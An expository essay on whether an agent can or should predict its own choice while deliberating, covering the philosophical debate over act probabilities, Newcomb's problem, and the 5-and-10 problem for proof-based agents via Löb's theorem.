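# Knowing one's own decision before making it: when self-prediction harms a choice, and when it can be ignored

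## What it means to know a decision before making it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, given what it wants and believes. Most beliefs that bear on a choice concern the world outside the agent, such as tomorrow's weather or a rival's plans. But an agent can also have a belief about which act it will choose in the decision it is now making. This belief is a self-prediction, and it can be certain ("I will take the job") or probable ("I will most likely take the job"). Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued over whether anyone can hold such a belief while still deliberating about which act to choose, and over how the belief affects the decision. More recently, these questions have come up in agent foundations, the abstract study of how reasoning agents, including computer programs, could work when they are part of the world they reason about.

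In the usual example, an agent may take one of two bills on a table, a $5 or a $10, and it cares only about the money. Suppose that it has somehow learned, before choosing, which bill it will take. If the news is that it will take the $10, nothing much seems to follow, because it was going to make the right choice anyway. If the news is that it will take the $5, the natural response is to take the $10 instead, in which case the news was false. Either way, the knowledge looks harmless. One reader, in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), wondered why an agent that knows its own act would bother to reason about a different one.

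In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the two bills to argue that knowing one's decision in advance creates a real difficulty. To take the $10 for a reason, the agent has to compare what would happen if it took the $10 with what would happen if it took the $5. If it already knows which it will take, it has to work out the consequences of something it knows to be false, and several standard methods for doing that fail. Often the failure does no harm. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Demski gives the example of a person who knows he will take the $10 and imagines that he would have to be blind to take the $5. The belief is silly, but he still gets $10. The failure does harm when an agent takes the $5, knows that it is taking the $5, and cannot find out that the $10 is better because it has similarly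 silly beliefs about taking the $10. Demski thinks a human would hardly end up in this position, but that a formal reasoner could quite easily.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

How that could happen depends on how an agent compares acts. The standard measure is expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces it with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying changes its probability. If passing is worth 100 to him, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and his chance of passing is 0.9 with studying and 0.4 without, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying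 has 0.4 × 100 = 40.

The calculation needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, and most of the trouble with self-prediction comes from that "if". One way to read it is as a conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of A:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

This works well for the student. But if an agent is certain it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and ends up with any particular sum. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has no score for the $10 to compare with its score for the $5.

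Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, suggests that an agent might avoid dividing by zero by simply having a conditional probability for a consequence given an act, even where it gives the act probability zero. The ratio would then constrain only those conditional probabilities whose condition has some chance of being true. But in the case of the two bills, where the ratio no longer applies, the probability calculus would allow the agent to be sure that it would get nothing if it took the $10, so a sensible probability has to come from some other source.

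An agent that reasons by logic, without probabilities, has a different problem. Logicians often use "if A then B" as a material conditional, which is true whenever A is false, whatever B may be. On a dry day, "if it is raining, the match is off" and "if it is raining, the match is on" are both true in this sense. Likewise, for an agent that knows it will take the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" are both true. If the agent finds the second sentence and uses it to compare the bills, it will take the $5, which keeps the sentence true. Demski and Garrabrant give a short program that takes the $5 by proving a conditional of this sort.

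People weighing a choice normally mean something closer to "if I were to take the $10, I would have $10" than to the material conditional. Under the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a sentence is true when its second part holds in the nearest possible world where its first part holds. The sentence is therefore no longer true just because the agent will not take the $10. This looks like the right fix for a human chooser, but less clearly so for a program whose code fixes its output, because "the program takes the $10" may contradict the code and so hold in no possible world. Stalnaker's rule counts a conditional with an impossible first part as true, so any claim about what would happen if the program took the $10 would again be true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such agents need a way to reason about logically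 impossible suppositions, which most accounts of "what if" leave out.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Even when no act has probability zero, theorists disagree about how to interpret the "if". Under evidential decision theory, which uses the conditional probability above, the agent considers how good the news would be if it learned it had done each act, and chooses the act with the best news. Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Studying is good news about the exam because it helps the student pass, so the two theories agree in his case.

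They differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

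| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one box. The causal calculation starts from the fact that the money is already in place. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the agent should take both, whatever q is.

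The predictor makes the forecast, and the agent need not predict its own choice. But if it does, its prediction affects the causal calculation. An agent that is nearly sure it will take both boxes, and that trusts the predictor, must also be nearly sure that the opaque box is empty, so its q is close to zero. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't change the ranking, because taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 at every value of q. In problems where the better act depends on q, a self-prediction could change the choice.

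Causal decision theory also handles the choice between the $5 and $10 bills better. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how outcomes depend on its acts, and never divides by the probability of an act. If the agent is sure that taking a bill means getting it, it values taking the $10 bill at $10, even if it is certain that it will take the $5. However, the formula takes these hypotheses as given. Demski and Garrabrant ask where an agent that models itself as just another part of the world should get them.

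### Predicting and deciding

A person can come to know which bill they will take in two different ways. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, gives the example of a player in a match, who may predict that she will lose or decide to lose. Either way she believes she will lose, but she has answered a different question. If she predicts it, she has answered *whether she will lose*, which she could ask about anybody, and her reasons are evidence, such as her opponent being stronger. If she decides it, she has answered *whether to lose*, which she can ask only about herself, and her reasons are whatever she thinks speaks in favour of losing.

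No amount of evidence about what a person will do answers his question of whether to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and so predicts that he will walk. But to walk intentionally, he still has to decide to, and when he does, he will be thinking of the fresh air or some other reason for walking, not the scientists' track record.

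Someone who says "I know I will take the $10" may therefore just be reporting a decision. That knowledge cannot spoil the deliberation, because the deliberation is over. Much apparent foreknowledge is probably like this. Oldenquist's encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction* (1967) lists ways people mistake something else for knowledge of a decision they have yet to make. A man may have already decided, and confuse the decision with its later announcement. He may have decided tentatively, plan to reconsider at the last moment, and assume he knows how the reconsideration will turn out. Or he may have a good guess and call it knowledge. Several philosophers of the period, including Stuart Hampshire and Carl Ginet, went further and held that a person who knows what he will try to do tomorrow has either already decided or believes that the matter is not up to him.

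Hieronymi gives a case that seems to fit neither description. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is confident that she will, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement enough to be confident of it too. Yet she has not decided. The decision is momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons for it in the way her friend expects her to. She still thinks the matter is in her hands, since her friend predicts that *she will decide* to adopt. Her belief is a self-prediction in the sense that matters here, because it rests on evidence and concerns a choice that is still open and still hers. In the case of the two bills, the corresponding agent would have read its own code, or heard from someone who has, but not yet reached for either bill.

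### Impossible, idle or harmful

Critics of self-prediction have made three claims that are easy to confuse because they all seem to be objections to the same thing.

Some philosophers claim that self-prediction is impossible during deliberation. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent does not give probability one or zero to any of the options it is choosing among, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. He counts G. L. S. Shackle, Ginet and Richard Jeffrey among the many defenders of some version of the weak thesis. The strong thesis has fewer defenders, chiefly Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan is that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek takes the slogan to mean that one cannot *rationally* have such probabilities, even if some people do have them, but he still rejects it.

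Another claim is that self-prediction is useless to the person deciding. Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision maker picks the act he likes most, however probable it is that he will pick it, so there is no point in attributing to him a probability for that act. Rabinowicz answers that even if this were true, it would not be enough to exclude such probabilities. An agent may well have had one before it began to deliberate, based on good evidence, and starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence. Rabinowicz sees no reason to drop the belief if it does no harm, so he says Spohn would have to show that such probabilities are harmful.

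The remaining claim, that self-prediction is harmful, takes more than one form. Demski and Garrabrant describe a logical harm, in which an agent that knows what it will do loses any sound way to evaluate the alternatives. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, describes a practical harm. She borrows an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a would-be marathon runner has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner treats that figure like a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery, she treats something that is up to her as though it were not, and she may bring about the failure she expects. Vavova considers it a mistake to make the prediction in this spirit, but she does not claim that making it is impossible.

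These claims cannot all belong to one case against self-prediction, because self-prediction cannot harm anyone if it is impossible. Whether it can be both idle and harmful depends on what "plays no role" means. It can mean that an agent does not need the belief to decide well, or that the belief has no effect on the agent's reasoning. Spohn's argument supports only the first reading. The agent that knows it will take the $5 does not need that knowledge, but the knowledge still affects its reasoning through the conditionals about the $10. Spohn's argument therefore leaves open whether an agent can ignore a belief it does not need.

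### This choice, later choices, and habits

Levi opposed predicting one's present choice but had no objection to predicting later ones. As Rabinowicz reports, Levi thought that an agent at the first stage of a plan can assign probabilities to what it will choose at the second, just as it can to the choices of other people. Sensible plans often depend on such predictions. Professor Procrastinate, a stock example in this literature, knows that if he agrees to review a book, he will never write the review. Hieronymi thinks he should decline the invitation, and it is hard to see how he could reach that conclusion without the prediction.

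Knowing one's own desires and habits is even more ordinary. An agent that did not know it preferred more money to less would have no reason to favour either bill. Vavova warns the marathon runner against betting on her own failure, but also points out that a long-time smoker benefits from knowing how hard it is to quit. Otherwise he may try to quit during a stressful month and without support.

But an agent can easily predict its own choice from knowledge of this kind. If it knows that it wants money, that it acts on what it wants, and that $10 is more than $5, it can infer which bill it will take. Game theorists have long built the same inference into their models. Rabinowicz notes that a player who knows he is rational and can work out which acts are rational must know which acts he will not perform.

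The passage of time has a similar effect. Levi allows that on Monday an agent may predict, on good evidence, what it will choose on Tuesday. On Tuesday the choice is a present one, but the agent still has the evidence and remembers its conclusion. If it cannot have a self-prediction while it deliberates, it must no longer hold the belief it formed on Monday.

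## Whether an agent can predict its choice while deliberating

The weak thesis excludes only act probabilities of zero and one, so a deliberating agent can still think it 70% likely that it will take the $10. The strong thesis rules out intermediate probabilities like this one too. Besides Shackle, Ginet and Jeffrey, Rabinowicz counts Pears, Goldman, Schick and Levi among the supporters of the weak thesis. Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis, and Hájek adds that Gilboa, Huw Price and Jennie Louise have advocated some version of it.

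Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects that the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz words it, though for trivial reasons. An agent facing the two bills can be certain that it will take one or the other. Also, an event with probability zero can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads could settle somewhere other than one half, even though the probability of this is zero. Levi therefore prefers to say that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it is certain of rules the option out.

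The strong thesis affects more than an agent's beliefs about its own acts. Suppose that the agent has a probability for some event E, and also knows how likely E is if it does A and if it does not. The probability of A then follows by arithmetic:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. An agent that thinks the box is 30% likely to be full must then think itself (0.30 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 30%, likely to take one box. So if it may not have a belief about how likely it is to take one box, it may not have one about how likely the box is to be full. Levi accepts this sort of consequence. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and so cannot be a case in which causal decision theory conflicts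 with its rivals. Hájek thinks the consequences count against the thesis. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can have no opinion on how likely she is to worry until he has chosen.

### Betting on one's own act

Spohn's main argument for the strong thesis starts from the usual way of measuring a probability. A bet on a proposition has a price C and pays a stake S if the proposition is true. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet with a price of 90 and a stake of 200, so its betting rate, C/S, is 0.45. On the traditional view, this ratio is the agent's probability for the proposition. Only the ratio should matter, so the agent should still be equally willing to buy or sell if the price and stake both double, at least while the sums stay small.

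Now suppose that the bet is on the agent's own choice. The agent can do A, which has an expected utility of 10, or B, which has an expected utility of 12, with the bets in the same units. Without a bet it would do B. If it buys a bet on A and then does A, it gets 10 plus the net gain from the bet, S − C. Spohn's claim, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that the agent should buy the bet whenever

eu(A) + (S − C) > eu(B)

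In this case, it should buy any bet with a net gain above 2.

| Stake S | Price C | Ratio C/S | Net gain S − C | A with the bet | B without it | Does the agent buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 13 | 12 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12 | No |

The two bets have the same ratio, but the agent buys one and refuses the other. So there is no ratio at which it finds bets on A fair, and it has no betting rate for A. If probabilities are betting rates, it has no probability for A either.

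Rabinowicz replies that buying a bet on A is not the same as deciding to do A. If the agent pays 2 for the first bet and then does B, it ends up with 10, when it could have had 12. If p is the probability that it does A after buying the bet, it ends up with 13p + 10(1 − p) on average, so the bet is worth buying only if p is above 2/3. Spohn seems to assume that p is 1, as if the agent were certain that it would act rationally. But an agent that is certain of this, and can work out which act is rational, is also certain of what it will do. That contradicts the weak thesis, which Spohn surely did not mean to give up.

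Rabinowicz repairs the argument by assuming only that the agent thinks it would probably follow through. Before anyone offers the bet, the agent thinks A unlikely. The offer gives it a reason to do A, so it now thinks A likely. Its response to the offer therefore can't reveal how probable it thought A was beforehand. But the same reasoning applies to future acts. If somebody offers me good odds on my eating pizza next Tuesday, I gain a reason to eat it then, yet few people would conclude that I can have no idea what I will eat.

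One way to save the distinction is to suppose that the agent forgets the bet as soon as it makes it. The bet then can't affect what the agent does on Tuesday, so the odds it accepts can show what it expects to do. This doesn't help with a present choice, because the agent decides on the bet and the act together and has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore concedes that if probabilities are betting rates, a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its options. But he thinks we should reject that assumption. When an offer to bet would change a belief, the offer is a bad way to measure the belief, but the agent may still have it.

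Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would measure an agent's probability for its own act A. The agent commits itself to trade a bet on A at a fixed price, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell, so the commitment gives it no new motive for or against A. Suppose the agent thinks A is 40% likely and the bet pays 5 if it does A. At a price of 2, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero, since 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0. At any other price, one of the two has a negative expected value, and an agent that judges a gamble by its worst expected value would refuse. The only ratio of price to stake it would accept is therefore its probability for A. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including one of Levi's, give a different result. The arrangement is hopeless as a practical test, but it gives some meaning to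 an act probability that ordinary bets cannot measure.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed to define degrees of belief by the gambles an agent would accept. They compare these gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can set as it likes, and an observer can work out what the agent believes and wants from the settings. Adding a bet on how the agent will set one of the switches only adds a reward for setting it that way. Ramsey's model has no place for a present act probability. But Liu and Price think it is trivial to build a model that has one. They imagine an agent with a phone assistant that forecasts the agent's choices from its past purchases and dinner reservations. If we count the assistant's forecasts as the agent's own where the agent has none, the combined system has act probabilities.

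### Levi on what counts as an option

Levi also argues from bets, but in his version the agent ends up with a betting rate of 1. If the same agent is offered a bet on B, the better act, it has four options, since it can take or refuse the bet and do either act. Taking the bet and doing B is worth 12 + (S − C), where S is the stake and C is the price. Even if the price is as high as the stake, this is 12, more than the agent can get by doing A. It should therefore be willing to pay the full stake for the bet. If its betting rate is its probability, it is certain that it will do B.

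Levi also holds that once an agent is certain it will not do A, A is no longer an option for it, even if it still has the power to do A and thinks A would be better. So if the agent has act probabilities, B is its only option. The same would be true of any other choice, so an agent's only options would be the best ones. Rules of rational choice, which are meant to sort good options from bad, would then have nothing to reject. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he rules out act probabilities to avoid it. He claims that an agent cannot have such probabilities, use them to calculate expected utilities, and still have a use for rules of choice, but not that the probabilities are contradictory in themselves.

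Rabinowicz objects that an agent willing to take a bet and then do B may not be willing to take the bet by itself. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he has some doubt that he will also swerve. An agent may likewise be willing to pay 5 for a bet that returns 5 if it does B, and then do B. But if there is any chance that it will do A, the bet by itself is a bad one. Rabinowicz thinks we could learn how likely the agent thinks B is only from the price it would pay for the bet by itself.

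Levi answers that the doubt does not apply to his example. The agent has the option of taking the bet and doing B, and having an option means being sure that one will carry it out if one chooses it. A bet "by itself" makes sense only for someone who doesn't control whether A or B happens. That person is not deliberating between them, so Levi does not object to their predicting what will happen.

Levi seems to be right about the combined choice, but then we can infer from the rate of 1 only that the agent prefers B and can have it. Levi says that a betting rate found in this way would not show how likely the agent thinks the act is. So he and Rabinowicz agree that bets cannot measure act probabilities during deliberation. But Levi thinks a probability is for fixing expected utilities, and hence betting rates, so one that can't do this is of no use to the agent. For Rabinowicz, a probability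 is first of all the strength of a belief, and betting is just one of the things we do with beliefs.

The argument also depends on Levi's view of options, which Rabinowicz grants only for the sake of argument. He points out that I may be sure I won't do something just because I am sure I won't consider it, and still think I might well do it if I considered it. It would be less controversial to say that an act is not an option if I believe I wouldn't do it even after thinking it over. Hájek objects more bluntly that an agent who is certain it will have the red wine is still able to have the white.

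Hájek also questions how the agent becomes certain in the first place. A rational agent need not be sure that it is rational, let alone that it will still be rational when it chooses. Even if it is sure, it may not know which act is rational until it has deliberated, and until then the worse acts are still serious possibilities. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees at once which acts are best. But such an agent has no need to deliberate, and Hájek says that the slogan should then be that rationality crowds out deliberation. This reply is convincing for an agent that still has to work out that B is worth 12 and A is worth 10. It is less convincing for an agent that has already worked this out, though that agent has little deliberation left for a prediction to disturb.

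### Whether act probabilities have any use

Levi also accepts Spohn's simpler argument that an agent has no use for act probabilities when it chooses, and calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", meaning a by-product with no effect of its own. Rabinowicz doubts that they are useless, because an agent can reasonably spend less time on an option that looks poor at the outset and that it is unlikely to choose anyway. He adds that changes in act probabilities could explain why some people waver between options as they deliberate. In correspondence that Rabinowicz reports, Spohn replied that both uses belong to a theory of the process of deliberation, and that decision theory is not such a theory.

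The dispute over self-prediction is about agents that deliberate, even if Spohn is right about the scope of decision theory. For these agents, the first use Rabinowicz describes could also cause harm. An agent that expects to take the $5, and so gives little thought to the $10, may never notice that the $10 is better.

### What an agent knows about itself

Two other arguments for the strong thesis, which Hájek takes from Price, appeal to what it is to be an agent. The first is that an agent has no evidence, from its own point of view, about what it will choose. The second is that its authority over its own acts overrides any evidence it might have. Hájek answers the first by pointing out that an agent usually has plenty of evidence, such as its past choices and those of similar people. It may also have a slight inclination towards the red wine that nobody else can detect. Observers can predict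 the choice without this information, so it would be odd if the agent, who has it, could not. He answers the second by arguing that if the agent's authority overrides everyone else's evidence, then the observers are the ones who should have no opinion about the choice.

Louise discusses an argument that someone who deliberates assumes they can act on reasons, while someone who predicts their own choice assumes they are just an object moved by causes. Hájek sees no conflict between the two. People predict each other's choices all the time, often by imagining themselves in the other person's position, and still treat each other as agents.

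He also thinks that we do judge how likely we are to choose things. Someone choosing a drink can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Or suppose she is deciding between two university jobs, and the dean at one of them raises the salary by $10,000. She would naturally think that she has become more likely to accept that job, although she has not finished deliberating.

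Vavova replies that Hájek's examples are choices that are too easy to carry out. Someone who chooses the red wine will have no trouble drinking it. But a person who resolves to stay married for life or to quit smoking may know that most such resolutions fail. If she believes she will succeed, she seems to believe against her evidence. If she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how her resolution can be sincere. The remaining possibility is that we should never make difficult resolutions. Vavova thinks that anyone who rejects the strong thesis needs to explain how to avoid this problem, and that Hájek doesn't.

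Vavova herself proposes that deliberation complicates prediction without excluding it. In the marathon example, a bookmaker can treat the runner's poor record like poor odds in a lottery, because he only wants to know what will happen. The runner is asking what to do, so her record should affect her thinking differently. Vavova suggests that the runner might accept the record as a measure of her objective chances but have more confidence in herself than it warrants, because whether she trains is up to her. This would break the widely held rule that one's confidence should match the objective chances one knows. Or the runner might treat the record as weaker evidence than lottery odds. Vavova doesn't work out either idea in detail, but in both the runner still has a probability for her own success. The example is also largely about keeping to a plan over months of training, and Levi allows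 an agent to predict its later choices. So Vavova gives a good reason to doubt the claim in Hájek's title that deliberation *welcomes* prediction, but not much support for the strong thesis.

### Epistemic freedom

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, goes further than Hájek and holds that act probabilities are compulsory, not just allowed. In his model, as Liu and Price describe it, an agent becomes more confident that it will decide on an act A as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and it has decided when it is certain. The agent also takes its decision to be effective, so the probability that it does A, given that it decides on A, is 1. An agent with probabilities for its decisions will therefore have probabilities for its acts.

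Joyce recognises that this looks like wishful thinking. An agent that changes its mind goes from being certain it will refuse a job to being certain it will accept, and it may have learned nothing about itself in between. He answers with an idea from David Velleman, who argued in 1989 that agents have "epistemic freedom" about their own actions. Suppose that believing I will accept the job would make it true that I accept, and believing I will refuse would make it true that I refuse. Then I may believe either, whatever my evidence was beforehand, because coming to believe it gives me evidence that it is true. Joyce applies this idea to beliefs about decisions. Jenann Ismael similarly holds that a decision is a belief that makes itself true, and so counts as an unusual kind of knowledge.

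The idea may not explain as much as it should. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is bound to be true. Yet someone may have excellent evidence beforehand about how the coin will land, and the inscriptions give them no reason to ignore it. Likewise, the fact that my belief will be well supported once I have it doesn't show that I may disregard the evidence I have now.

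### Whether Joyce and Levi really disagree

Joyce criticizes Levi, but Liu and Price argue that the two hold nearly the same position. Joyce accepts what he calls the evidential autonomy thesis, that a rational agent may, while deliberating, ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. He also agrees that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is always a fallacy, and that an act's probability should play no part in calculating its expected utility. Like Levi, he describes act probabilities as a kind of epiphenomenon. On Liu and Price's reading, what Joyce calls a growing belief that one will do A is what Ramsey or Levi would call a growing intention to do it. Levi accepts intentions but objects to predictions that rest on ordinary evidence, and Joyce agrees that such evidence does not bind someone who is deliberating.

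In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price explain this common ground by what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my state of mind, because for me the question of what I believe comes down to what is true. Richard Moran, whose account they follow, thinks something similar happens with action. When I ask myself what I am going to do now, I look for reasons to do one thing or another, and I learn what I will do by deciding. Hieronymi makes the same point about *whether I will* and *whether to*, except that here the second question also replaces the first.

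Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning, the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer both questions, but his forecasts keep turning out wrong, so the owner instead asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. If Moran is right, the guest can only hear the second question as a repetition of the first. He could consult a phone that predicts his breakfasts, but the phone is not responsible for the order, so it is not part of the agent in Moran's sense.

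Liu and Price also answer Hájek's complaint that an agent's act probabilities would have to disappear when it starts to deliberate and return when it has finished. They imagine a Miss Marple who was 75% sure at noon that the butler did it, learned something new at lunch, and is now pacing the garden. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she has no new probability yet. Anyone who needs time to revise a belief will have periods like this without a probability. But Liu and Price accept that we could equally say that Marple still has her old probability, marked as under review, and the same of an agent that predicted its choice before it began to deliberate.

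Liu and Price are probably right that much of the dispute is about what to call a belief. But they also say that Joyce's version of the common view is a little too weak, and this disagreement is substantive. Joyce thinks the agent still has evidence about what it will do, but *may* ignore it. Liu and Price think the agent has stopped asking the question to which that evidence is relevant, so it can't choose to take the evidence into account. If Joyce is right, an agent could use the evidence and reason badly with it.

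### What follows for the charge of harm

If an agent cannot have a self-prediction while deliberating, then no self-prediction can spoil its deliberation. But the main defenders of the strong thesis don't quite claim that it cannot have one. Levi says that an agent *should not* have act probabilities that guide its choice, and he allows that it could have them without contradicting itself. An agent might therefore have one anyway and suffer for it. On Levi's view of options, the harm could be severe, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 does not have the $10 as an option until it gives up that certainty, even if it knows that the $10 is better.

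If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, the same agent can still take the $10, and its self-prediction need not do any harm, but neither of them shows that self-prediction is always harmless. Rabinowicz sees no harm in act probabilities, though he treats them as separate from the agent's estimate of what each act would bring. Joyce requires that separation, since he keeps the probability of an act out of the calculation of its expected utility. An agent that compares the bills using material conditionals does not meet this requirement. Once it is certain that it will take the $5, it can derive any claim about what would follow from taking the $10. Transparency would not protect a program that works out its own output while it is still choosing, either. The program can make the forecast, as the guest's phone can, whether or not we call the result a belief, and it may then use the forecast to choose,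 which the phone does not do.

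## How proving one's own act can lead to the worse act

A program can work out the consequences of its own output and still choose well. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes two programs, a world and an agent. The world program runs the agent program, which chooses an act, and then returns a number that measures how good the outcome is. Both programs are deterministic and the agent can read the source code of both, so it is uncertain only about what it has not yet worked out.

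The agent searches for mathematical proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent does A, the world returns U". It then does the act paired with the largest U it has found. In Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the opaque box by running the agent itself, so the prediction is always right. The agent can easily prove, without looking at its own code, that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box.

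The agent's code fixes a single output, so its other acts are logically impossible, and an impossible premise implies anything. Slepnev explains why this doesn't harm this agent. If the agent proved that it would not take one box, it could then prove that taking one box yields a trillion dollars. It would then take one box, so its first conclusion would be false. So if its proof system proves only truths, the agent can't prove that it will reject an act, unless it does so too late in the search to use the result. This protection comes from how the agent picks among its proofs, and a slightly different program lacks it.

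### A program that takes the $5

The agent program that Demski and Garrabrant wrote for the two bills searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x larger than y before its time runs out, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world program gives the agent whichever bill it takes. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though we would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so to take the $10.

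The conditionals in these proofs are material, so each is true whenever its first part is false. Some of them are true whatever the agent does, but others depend on its choice:

| Statement | If the agent takes the $5 | If the agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| "If I take the $5, I get $5" | True | True |
| "If I take the $10, I get $10" | True | True |
| "If I take the $10, I get $0" | True | False |
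| "If I take the $5, I get $0" | False | True |

Demski and Garrabrant call a statement like "If I take the $10, I get $0" a spurious counterfactual. It is true only if the agent does not take the $10, and an agent that relies on it will leave the $10.

We still need to explain how the agent could prove the statement before choosing. One way to prove what a program will do is to run it and record every step. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that an agent's actual decision is therefore always provable, and that we can only hope the agent doesn't find a proof before it decides. The agent can't find the step-by-step record during its search, because the record would have to include the whole search and so would be too long. But there is a shorter proof, which uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

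### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains, we can encode a proof as a number, so a sentence of arithmetic can express the claim that a sentence φ has a proof. Logicians write this sentence as □φ. PA can use □φ in its own proofs. By contrast, "PA ⊢ φ" is our own statement, from outside the system, that PA proves φ. The theorem is:

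If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if the system can prove that a sentence is true if provable, then it can prove the sentence itself.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes the conditional for every sentence. When φ is a contradiction, the conditional is equivalent to "φ is not provable", which means that PA is consistent. Levine notes that Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

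The proof is short. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists the three facts about provability that it needs. If the system proves A, it also proves □A. It can prove that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. And it can prove that if A is provable, so is □A. The proof also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that the system has proved □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

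1. If ψ is provable, so is the equivalent sentence "if ψ is provable, then φ".
2. If ψ is provable, it is also provable that ψ is provable.
3. From these two lines, if ψ is provable, φ is provable too.
4. By the assumption, if φ is provable, φ is true. So if ψ is provable, φ is true.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
6. It can therefore prove that ψ is provable, and φ follows by line 4.

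### Applying the theorem to the two bills

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Demski and Garrabrant's argument then has these steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable, and that the agent searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
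4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can go through them itself. It thereby proves that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent needs no prior reason to take the $5 and no evidence that it tends to. It only needs to be a program that would take the $5 if it proved P. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the fault to a hidden rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". If the agent takes the $5, P is true, and if it takes the $10, it gets $10 and P is false. A proof that it will take the $5 is therefore also a proof that the $5 is better, so the agent follows the rule and treats a prediction of its act as a reason for the act. *pitfalls with proofs* describes a robot that openly follows such a rule, always doing what it proves it will do. By the same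 theorem, the robot can be led to do anything.

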